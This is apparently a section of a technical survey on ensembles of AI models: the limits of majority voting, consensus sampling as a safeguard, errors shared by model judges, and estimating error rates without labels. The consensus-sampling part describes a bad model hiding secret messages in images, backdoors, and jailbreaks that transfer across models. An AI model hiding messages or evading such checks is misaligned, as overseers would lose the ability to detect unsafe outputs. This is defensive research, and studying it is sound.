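As with the aerial detectors, choosing among existing answers can't help on questions that every model gets wrong. Chen calls the share of such questions β. A vote, a router that picks one model for each question, or any other method that outputs one of the models' own answers can therefore be right on at most 1 − β of questions. The most it can gain over the best single model is

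P(best model is wrong) − β

Methods that write a new answer from several old ones are not subject to this limit.

Chen measured β on three hard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Best model | β | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0% | 100% |

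The limit of 100% on GPQA is probably the same kind of luck as in the Colombian study, because when 52 models choose among four options, at least one will almost always be right. Chen tested this by removing the options from 79 of the questions and having the models write their own answers. Every model was then wrong on 10 of them (12.7%), compared with none when the options were given. A panel of five language models graded the written answers, so some of these failures could be grading mistakes, but the change is large.

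Pairwise error correlations don't determine β. In the earlier example of three models that are each wrong on 10% of inputs, with each pair wrong together on 5%, β is 5% if all three pairs fail on the same inputs and 0% if each pair fails on different ones. The second case has the higher limit, but its majority vote is wrong more often, so a high limit doesn't mean that a vote can come close to it.

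In practice, combining models rarely beats using the best one. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the majority vote scored 10 percentage points lower on MMLU-Pro and 2 points lower on a mix of easier benchmarks. Routers did little better on the easier mix. One trained on question text achieved about 9% of the possible gain, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Chen had GPT-5-mini choose a model for each question, it chose the best overall model every time.

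### When a vote should beat its best member

With three models, a majority vote gains a question over the best model when that model is wrong and both others are right. It loses one when the best model is right and both others are wrong. Let b be the best model's accuracy and c the accuracy of each of the others. If errors are independent, the vote wins overall when

(1 − b)c² > b(1 − c)²

which is the same as (c/(1 − c))² > b/(1 − b). If the best model is right on 90% of questions, its odds of being right are 9 to 1, so the others need odds better than 3 to 1, or an accuracy above 75%.

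Errors shared by the two weaker models raise this threshold. With b = 0.9 and c = 0.8, voting gains 2.8 points over the best model if all three models' errors are independent. If the two weaker models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, voting scores 3.6 points below the best model, because the weaker two outvote it much more often when it is right.

Real groups of models rarely meet the condition. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, checked every group of three from pools of 20 to 30 language models. The vote beat the best member in 9.95% of groups on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), and 0.61% on MuSiQue (which requires combining facts from several documents). On average, the vote lost a right answer from the best model about three to four times as often as it corrected a wrong one.

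Two features of this test make voting look worse than it might be in use. First, Kim identified the best model from the same questions used to score the vote. Choosing the best model on half of the questions and comparing it with the vote on the other half raised the three rates to about 16%, 13% and 3%. Second, Kim counts a question as lost whenever two of the three models are wrong, even if their answers differ. A rule that uses the best model's answer when all three disagree would lose the question only when the other two give the same wrong answer. If that happens in a quarter of the cases where both are wrong, the accuracy they need falls from 75% to 60%.

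Diversity helps most between models of similar accuracy. Chen took a group of models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared votes among three different models with votes among three answers from the best single model. The mixed vote was better by 2.7 points on average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimates how differently two models write by how poorly a program compresses their texts together. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for high diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones than equally capable groups.

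Marjanović and colleagues tested pools drawn from 23 models on hard science questions and found that when models were added regardless of their quality, larger pools nearly always did worse relative to their best member. The few pools that beat their best member under voting mostly contained models from one family. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, voting over five answers from the best model raised its score from 29.4% to 32.2%, and most mixed pools scored lower than that.

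A vote among models should be more accurate than the best single model when the models are close in accuracy, seldom fail on the same questions, and give different wrong answers when they do. If one model is clearly stronger and there are enough labelled questions to identify it, using that model alone is usually better.

### Why a median resists one bad model

Votes that count identical outputs don't work for essays or images, because two models will almost never produce exactly the same one. Inspecting the output may not help either, because a model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking image so that no inspection can detect it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead proposes comparing the probabilities that several models assign to an output.

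Suppose three models can each produce one of three texts. Models 1 and 2 are safe, and model 3 strongly favours an unsafe text:

| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median | Mean of two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe text A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.225 |
| Safe text B | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Unsafe text | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

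Averaging gives the unsafe text a probability of 31%, because one model's 0.90 contributes 0.30 to the mean. A single model can't push the median above the higher of the other two values. The medians add up to 0.80, so rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the unsafe text a probability of 1.25%.

The median is hard to use directly because real models can produce an enormous number of texts and there is no known efficient way to sample from the rescaled medians.

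### Accepting an output or abstaining

Consensus sampling gets round this problem by drawing outputs from the models and accepting only some of them. The user has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe without knowing which, and sets a maximum number of rounds R. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Choose one of the k models at random and have it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
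3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest values divided by the mean of all k values.
4. If the output fails, return to step 1. After R failures, abstain.

In the example with s = 2, the first step produces the unsafe text 31% of the time, but the third step accepts it with a probability of 0.01/0.307, or 3.3%. It accepts safe text A with a probability of 0.225/0.35, or 64%. The chance that a round produces and accepts a given text is the mean of all k values times the acceptance probability. Since the acceptance probability is the mean of the s lowest values divided by the mean of all k, this chance equals the mean of the s lowest. Model 3 can make the unsafe text come up more often, but the text's acceptance probability then falls by the same factor.

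This leads directly to the safety bound. In any one round, the chance of accepting an unsafe output is at most the average risk of the s safest models, where a model's risk is its probability of producing an unsafe output. Over R rounds,

P(unsafe output) ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

In the example with R = 3, the bound is 3%, the actual risk is 1.8%, and the algorithm abstains 16% of the time. The bound holds for every possible set of unsafe outputs at once, so nobody has to define what "unsafe" means. Kalai and colleagues also prove that bad models can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information per answer, which is 2 bits for R = 3. Repeated requests can leak more in total.

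Unlike voting, the second step requires every model to calculate the probability of text that another model wrote. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, but not with a commercial service that returns only text.

### Low overlap and shared flaws

The bound on risk does not limit how often the algorithm abstains, which depends on the overlap between the safe models. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. In the example it is 0.40 + 0.39 + 0.01 = 0.80. With three models of which two are safe, an overlap of 0.2 guarantees only that the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ with R rounds. Lowering this limit below 5% takes 29 rounds, which raises the bound on risk to 29 times the safe models' average risk.

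Models overlap much less on long texts than on short ones, because small differences in word probabilities multiply. If a second model gives each of 500 words a probability just 1% lower than the model that wrote them, the whole text is about 150 times less likely under the second model. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models had little overlap even when trained in the same way. They expect more overlap on yes-or-no decisions and narrowly specified answers, which are also the cases where an ordinary vote works.

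Their image experiment avoids this difficulty. They used the image generator Janus-Pro-7B for all three sources and had one hide a 20-digit number in its images. On 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, while choosing a source at random would do so a third of the time. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. However, the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The experiment confirms that the algorithm works as designed but doesn't show how often it would abstain with separately trained models.

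Reliable Consensus Sampling, a variant in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), returns one of the rejected outputs instead of abstaining when all R rounds fail. Its risk bound therefore needs an extra term for the cases in which the original algorithm would have abstained.

High overlap doesn't help when the models share a flaw. If all of them are likely to give the same unsafe answer, the average risk of the safest s is also high, and the algorithm is likely to accept that answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect consensus sampling to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) than against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models from different developers.

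## Shared errors: what disagreement cannot reveal

Comparing two models' answers exposes an error only if the answers differ, so it misses false agreement, where both models accept the same false claim. The frequency of false agreement depends on each model's error rate and on how strongly the models' errors are correlated.

### The false-agreement rate

Suppose judges A and B each decide whether a claim is true, and consider only false claims. Let E₁ equal 1 when A wrongly accepts a claim and 0 otherwise, and define E₂ the same way for B. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the judges' error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both judges accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate.

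The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and a 0-or-1 variable with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to separate the overlap expected from independent errors, p₁p₂, from the overlap due to correlation. The total can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂. They also calculate the share of the more accurate judge's errors that the other judge exposes by disagreeing:

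error coverage = 1 − false agreement / min(p₁, p₂)

This differs from coverage in the earlier sense, the share of inputs that a system answers.

If A accepts 10% of false claims and B accepts 5%, the results are:

| Error correlation | False agreement | Share of B's errors that A exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

The correlation can't reach 1 because the two error rates differ. At 0.69, A already accepts every false claim that B accepts.

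Even a correlation of 0.3 makes false agreement five times as common as it would be with independent errors. Making both judges more accurate doesn't remove this effect. Halving both error rates while ρ stays at 0.3 lowers false agreement from 2.5% to 1.1%, but error coverage, the share of errors that disagreement reveals, rises only from 51% to 54%.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority's output. Some systems used disagreement as a warning instead. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railway signals turned red when two control programs disagreed. Some engineers also proposed testing safety software without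 known correct outputs, by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was right whenever they agreed.

These uses depend on separately written programs rarely failing together. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

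The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed on each of two of those inputs.

Voting still helped. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about one input in a million.

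The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to introduce N-version programming, and his former students. They blamed the result on the informal development methods of the students in the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they could find no evidence that the critics' own study had tested independence, and that a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities had confirmed their result.

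A more important objection for error detection is that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of its programs failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. This is reasonable for a system that must produce an answer, but programs with different wrong outputs still disagree, which is enough to trigger a warning. The 1,255 joint failures are therefore an upper limit on the failures that comparing the failing programs' outputs would have missed.

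In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reported clear evidence that several versions of a program are more reliable than one, but no agreement on how much more. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

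### Why separate versions fail together

Knight and Leveson found that students who had never met made the same programming mistakes. Four of the 27 programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

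Sharing a fault is neither necessary nor sufficient for programs to fail on the same input. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but those programs failed together on only eight inputs. Knight and Leveson also found that seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs could make both fail on the same input.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a general explanation. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

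P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard. In the earlier example of easy and hard pictures, θ is 0 on the easy half and 0.4 on the hard half. Its mean is 0.2 and its variance is 0.04, so the formula gives the same 8% of joint failures as before. The variance comes from the inputs, so keeping the programmers apart can't remove it.

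Using different methods might reduce shared errors. Suppose two versions are developed separately by groups that find different inputs hard, with failure probabilities θ₁(x) and θ₂(x). The probability that both fail on a random input is the product of their average failure probabilities plus the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂, which replaces the variance that applies when both versions come from the same group. The covariance is small if the inputs that are hard for one group aren't especially hard for the other, and it can be negative. To reduce shared errors, the methods therefore need different weaknesses as well as separate development.

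### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

More accurate language models seem more likely to make the same mistakes. A fit to Kim and colleagues' data on 71 models implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation below average accuracy, choose the same wrong option on 52% of the questions that both get wrong. For two models one standard deviation above average, the figure is 74%. On the leaderboard with 349 models, the corresponding rise is only about 5 percentage points.

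Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this rise. When the key is wrong on a question, two accurate models are likely to give the same right answer and both be marked wrong. As models become more accurate, these questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

Kim and colleagues' measure ignores questions that only one model gets wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a broader measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

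CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

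Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would agree on the right option 64% of the time and on the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3% of the time, or 65.3% in total. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.31. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, while the older measure, error consistency, counts them as agreement. This makes CAPA more useful for judging whether one model can be used to detect another's errors.

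The study divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggests that using Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, may not be enough to make models' errors differ.

Shared errors also distort grading. When nine language models graded free-text answers without an answer key, each gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the study controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% correct compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

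### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a panel of nine language models from seven families provides. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct.

For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r, the effective number of independent votes is

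k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the vote did worse than the best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. If the judges had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently of each other, the vote would have been right on about 94% of the first dataset.

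These figures also show how well disagreement worked as a warning. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. On the other 681 items, the majority was wrong about 251 times. Flagging every item with any disagreement would therefore catch about 90% of the panel's errors, but it would flag 68% of the items. Only 37% of the flagged items would be errors, compared with 28% of items chosen at random.

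All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, including the 29 unanimous errors. On the other 22, they gave different wrong labels, so their disagreement still provided a warning.

Many of the items are ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. On a separate test with clear right answers, in which the judges chose the better of two responses, the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

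Kohli finds that item difficulty explains only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the predicted 94%, but measures difficulty by how much people disagreed. An item can be easy for people and hard for every model, so the result doesn't refute Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, which defines difficulty as the models' probability of failing.

### Text answers compared with internal probes

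A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may contain information that its answer doesn't. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether judges that use activations share fewer errors than judges that use answers. They used 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters.

The claims came from TruthfulQA and four other datasets. Geometry of Truth contains short factual statements, BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, and IMDB contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Pairing the models on each dataset gave 498 combinations of two models and a dataset.

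The text judge's score was the probability that the model answered "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. The other judges were probes, simple classifiers trained on labelled claims to predict truth from a model's activations. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, while a logistic probe fits a logistic regression to the same data.

At their normal threshold, both text judges in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims, largely because the models answered yes too often. A bias like this forces errors to overlap. If two judges each accept 60% of false claims, at least 20% of false claims must be accepted by both. Gorbett and colleagues therefore adjusted each text judge's threshold so that the judge accepted as many claims as the probe it was compared with.

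| Judges | Expected if independent | Due to correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, matched to mass-mean probes | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Mass-mean probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Text, matched to logistic probes | 10.5% | 4.0% | 14.5% |
| Logistic probes | 4.6% | 4.2% | 8.8% |

The probes shared fewer errors than the text judges because they were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent, with an average error correlation of 0.28 for mass-mean probes and 0.25 for the matched text judges. A second probe exposed only about two-fifths of the better probe's errors. The comparison also favours the probes because they were trained on labelled claims and the text judges were not.

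A shared bias can make several models almost useless as checks on one another. In *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave daily recommendations to buy or sell US stocks. When all three made a recommendation in a calm market, they all recommended buying 97% of the time. They were therefore nearly always right or wrong together, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96.

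### Pairing models from different families

Using models from different families lowered the error correlation but barely changed the rate of shared errors. With mass-mean probes, the average correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 between them, and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

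Two families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in pairs from different families. They were also less accurate than average, which made such pairs look worse. With these models excluded, logistic false agreement was 8.4% both within and between families. Mass-mean false agreement was still 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them, but this difference was no longer significant among models of similar size.

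The benefit is so small because, under the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and choosing a model from another family removes only a modest part of that correlation. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring the errors of a specific pair is much more informative than knowing who developed the models.

Kohli's results agree. The average error correlation was only 0.047 higher for pairs of judges from the same family than for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 votes.

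### A lower bound from complementary claims

Measuring false agreement normally requires an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues show that pairs of complementary claims, of which exactly one is true, give a lower bound on false agreement without one. An example is "5 is less than 8" and "5 is greater than 8". If two judges both accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, even if nobody knows which it is.

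Suppose two judges examine 100 such pairs. On six pairs, both judges accept both claims, so the false-agreement rate is at least 6%. On another four, both accept the false claim and reject the true one. These four errors raise the real rate to 10%, but they look exactly like correct answers because the judges still accept one claim and reject the other.

Without labels or further assumptions, the lower bound cannot be raised. When two judges both accept one claim and reject its complement, they are both correct if the accepted claim is true and have made a shared flip if it is false, but their answers are the same in either case. The best upper bound is the share of pairs where both judges accept the same claim, which is usually too high to be useful. Methods that estimate error rates from unlabelled agreement do better only by adding assumptions about how errors occur.

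Gorbett and colleagues then used labels to calculate the share of false agreement that the lower bound accounted for. They excluded TruthfulQA because its answers don't form complementary pairs.

| Judges | Geometry of Truth | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, normal threshold | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Text, matched to mass-mean probes | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Mass-mean probes trained on both claims | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
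| Mass-mean probes trained on one claim | 81% | 20% | 46% | 32% |

The high shares in the first row are partly due to the models' tendency to say yes, which makes them accept both claims. Training a probe on both claims of each pair teaches it to give consistent answers, so more of its remaining errors are flips. On BoolQ, 73% of the false agreements between these probes were shared flips. A low bound can therefore mean either that the judges share few errors or that they are consistently wrong.

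The bound also fails if both claims in a pair are true, because two judges that correctly accept both would count as sharing an error. Gorbett and colleagues built their pairs from the structure of existing datasets, but someone checking new claims would have to write the complements and make sure exactly one claim in each pair was true.

### Finding the claims that both judges got wrong

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on both models' activations to find false claims among those that both probes had accepted. They compared it with the margin, a simple score that needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. By this score, an agreement is more suspect when the less certain probe was close to its decision threshold.

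| Method | AUROC with mass-mean probes | AUROC with logistic probes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the same dataset | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Detector trained on the other datasets | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Margin | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On Geometry of Truth, checking the most suspect 10% of agreements found 78% of the shared errors when the detector was trained on that dataset, but only 38% when it was trained on the other datasets. The probes were also trained on the other datasets in this test, which may explain part of the drop. With mass-mean probes, the transferred detector did worse than chance in 67 of 428 combinations of two models and a dataset.

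The second model was unnecessary, since a detector that used only the better model's activations was slightly more accurate than the one that used both. When the task was to find the mass-mean probes' shared errors, ranking the claims by the logistic probes' scores raised the AUROC to 0.90. Two models can share an error even when one model's activations contain enough information to detect it.

These averages exclude combinations with fewer than 20 shared errors, which were 144 of the 498 combinations for mass-mean probes and 265 for logistic probes. The results therefore provide little evidence about detecting the rare shared errors of very accurate judges.

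### What makes errors less alike

The best evidence for changing the training data and method comes from image classifiers. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues changed both, far more errors were made by only one model than when they changed the architecture. Their experiments don't show how much each change contributed. For language models, choosing a different developer or family is only a rough substitute for changing the data and method, perhaps because companies train on much of the same public text.

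People may be more independent judges than language models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This probably overstates the difference, because Kohli simulated the annotators by drawing labels at random from each item's 100 responses. Real annotators with consistent habits or misunderstandings would share more errors than the simulated ones.

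Asking the models in Kohli's panel to reason step by step raised their average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Letting models discuss their answers can remove their disagreement without removing their errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. In teams of copies of one model, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of the answers by 93%, but the error the copies shared on each question fell by only about 1%. Anyone using disagreement to detect errors should therefore record each model's answer before it sees the other models' answers.

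### Trading accuracy for diversity

Higher accuracy reduces the total number of shared errors, but the most accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models a similar tradeoff in software testing, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

For combining answers, accuracy usually matters more than diversity. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the average error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of a single model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Six of the nine judges on Kohli's panel were weak or redundant enough that removing any one of them made the majority vote more accurate.

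A less accurate partner can expose more of a judge's errors than a more accurate one. Suppose we can pair judge B, which accepts 5% of false claims, with either C or D. Judge C is as accurate as B, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Judge D accepts 15% of false claims, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with B's. By the formula, 2.2% of false claims get past both B and C, while 1.5% get past both B and D. C therefore exposes 57% of B's errors and D exposes 69%, even though D makes three times as many errors as C.

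However, D also raises more false alarms. Suppose the judges wrongly reject true claims at the same rates and with the same correlations. C then disputes 2.9% of true claims that B accepted, while D disputes 13.5%. If half of all claims are true, about half of C's objections to claims that B accepted are right, compared with a fifth of D's. D is the better partner only if the extra errors it finds justify checking about three times as many objections.

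## Estimating error rates from agreement without an answer key

An error-rate estimate is a single number for a whole dataset, such as the estimate that classifier A is wrong on about 12% of the pictures, whereas an error detector flags individual outputs. The estimate can help someone choose between models or notice that a model has got worse, and it can be accurate even if disagreement is poor at ranking individual cases.

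Even with unlabelled data, we know that when two models give different answers to a question with a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Two models that agree on every question must have the same error rate, but that rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

### Counting the possible scores

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a method on this asymmetry. The unknowns are how many items in the answer key have each label and how many of those each judge got right. The method lists every combination of these counts that fits the judges' observed outputs.

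Suppose a classifier labels ten pictures, four as "truck" and six as "bus". Its score consists of the number of real trucks, the number of trucks it labelled correctly and the number of buses it labelled correctly. Before anyone sees the labels, 286 scores are possible. Seeing them reduces this to 5 × 7 = 35, because between 0 and 4 of the "truck" labels can be right, and between 0 and 6 of the "bus" labels.

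Each combination of correct "truck" and "bus" label counts also determines the number of real trucks. If three "truck" labels and one "bus" label are correct, the other five "bus" labels must belong to trucks, so there are eight trucks.

The 35 scores still include a perfect one and a completely wrong one. A second classifier narrows the possibilities further. If the first classifier labels four pictures "truck" and the second labels seven, they can't both be perfect, because the answer key can't contain exactly four trucks and exactly seven.

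### An alarm for incompatible judges

The same reasoning gives an alarm for inaccurate judges. The user sets a minimum accuracy t that every judge must reach on every label. A program goes through all the possible label counts in the answer key and checks whether every judge could reach t. If no set of counts allows this, at least one judge must be below t on some label.

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, tried this on three language models that had marked 281 arithmetic answers as right or wrong. Mistral Large marked only 27 answers as wrong, and GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 as right. If Mistral Large caught more than half of the wrong answers, there were at most 53 of them. If GPT-4 Turbo recognised more than half of the right answers, there were at most 93 of those. That would make at most 146 answers in total, but there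 were 281. So Mistral Large missed at least half of the wrong answers, GPT-4 Turbo missed at least half of the right ones, or both.

This argument works for any number of labels. Each label has a minimum count, which is the fewest times any judge used it. The alarm must sound whenever t is greater than the sum of these counts divided by the number of items. For Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo, the sum is 27 + 47 = 74, so the alarm sounds whenever t is above about 26%.

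Measured against the answer key, both models scored below 50% on one label. Mistral Large caught 11% of the wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo recognised 48% of the right ones. The third model, Claude Haiku, scored above 50% on both labels. Pairing it with either failing model did not trigger the alarm.

A second example has three labels. In MT-Bench, a benchmark for language models that act as judges, a grader compares two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel took 25 comparisons graded by both GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators:

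| | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| The other grader | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| A possible answer key | 6 | 15 | 4 |

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm sounds at any minimum above about 45%, but these counts don't support that figure. With the key in the last row, the first grader could be right on 5 of 6, 10 of 15 and 4 of 4, and the second on 4 of 6, 15 of 15 and 3 of 4, so both would reach at least two-thirds on every label. This key also fits the item-by-item counts in Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), so the alarm should sound only above two-thirds. Both graders did fall below 50% on at least one label when measured against a vote of human experts, but logic alone couldn't have proved that.

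The alarm can't identify the faulty judge, because that depends on the unknown key. It also can't detect judges that fail in the same way. Judges that use every label equally often never set it off if the program compares only their totals, even if one answers "truck" exactly where the other answers "bus". Corrada-Emmanuel suggests counting pairs of answers to catch such cases. Even then, two judges that make identical mistakes look the same as two perfect ones. Checking complementary claims, as described in the previous section, can reveal some shared mistakes, but only those in which the judges contradict themselves.

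An alarm could also mean that the questions have no right answers. This is plausible, since human experts agreed on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons.

### Three classifiers with independent errors

Logic alone gives a set of possible scores. Choosing one as the estimate requires an assumption about how errors occur. In 2014 Platanios, Blum and Mitchell based their estimates on agreement rates, which anyone can measure without labels.

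Two classifiers that answer a yes-or-no question agree when both are right or both are wrong. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates and e₁₂ the share of inputs on which both are wrong. Their agreement rate is then

a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

This is true of any two classifiers. If their errors are independent, e₁₂ = e₁e₂, and the equation becomes

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Write c₁₂ for the left-hand side. Three classifiers give three equations of this kind. Multiplying the two that contain e₁ and dividing by the third leaves

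(1 − 2e₁)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of inputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24, so (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.64. Taking the square root gives 1 − 2e₁ = 0.8, or an error rate of 10%. The same steps give 20% and 30% for classifiers 2 and 3.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the error rates 90%, 80% and 70%. Swapping right and wrong answers leaves the agreement rates unchanged, so no amount of unlabelled data can rule out the negative root. The usual solution is to assume that most of the classifiers are better than chance.

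Independence is the more dangerous assumption. Suppose three classifiers each have an error rate of 20%, and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. Any two of them are both wrong on 12% of inputs and agree on 84%. The formula then gives an error rate of 8.8%, less than half the true rate, because it counts agreement on wrong answers as evidence of accuracy.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues also object that errors that are independent within each class may not be independent overall. Suppose half of the inputs are positive, and each classifier misses 40% of the positives but never raises a false alarm, so its overall error rate is 20%. If their errors are independent within each class, two such classifiers are both wrong on 8% of inputs, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent overall. The formula then estimates each classifier's error rate as 13.9% instead of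 20%.

The error rates of three classifiers can be estimated without an answer key from the frequencies of the eight possible combinations of their yes-or-no answers. The frequencies add up to 1, so they provide seven independent equations. There are also seven unknowns: the share of positives and two error rates for each classifier. The equations have exactly two solutions, the real one and the one with the positive and negative labels swapped.

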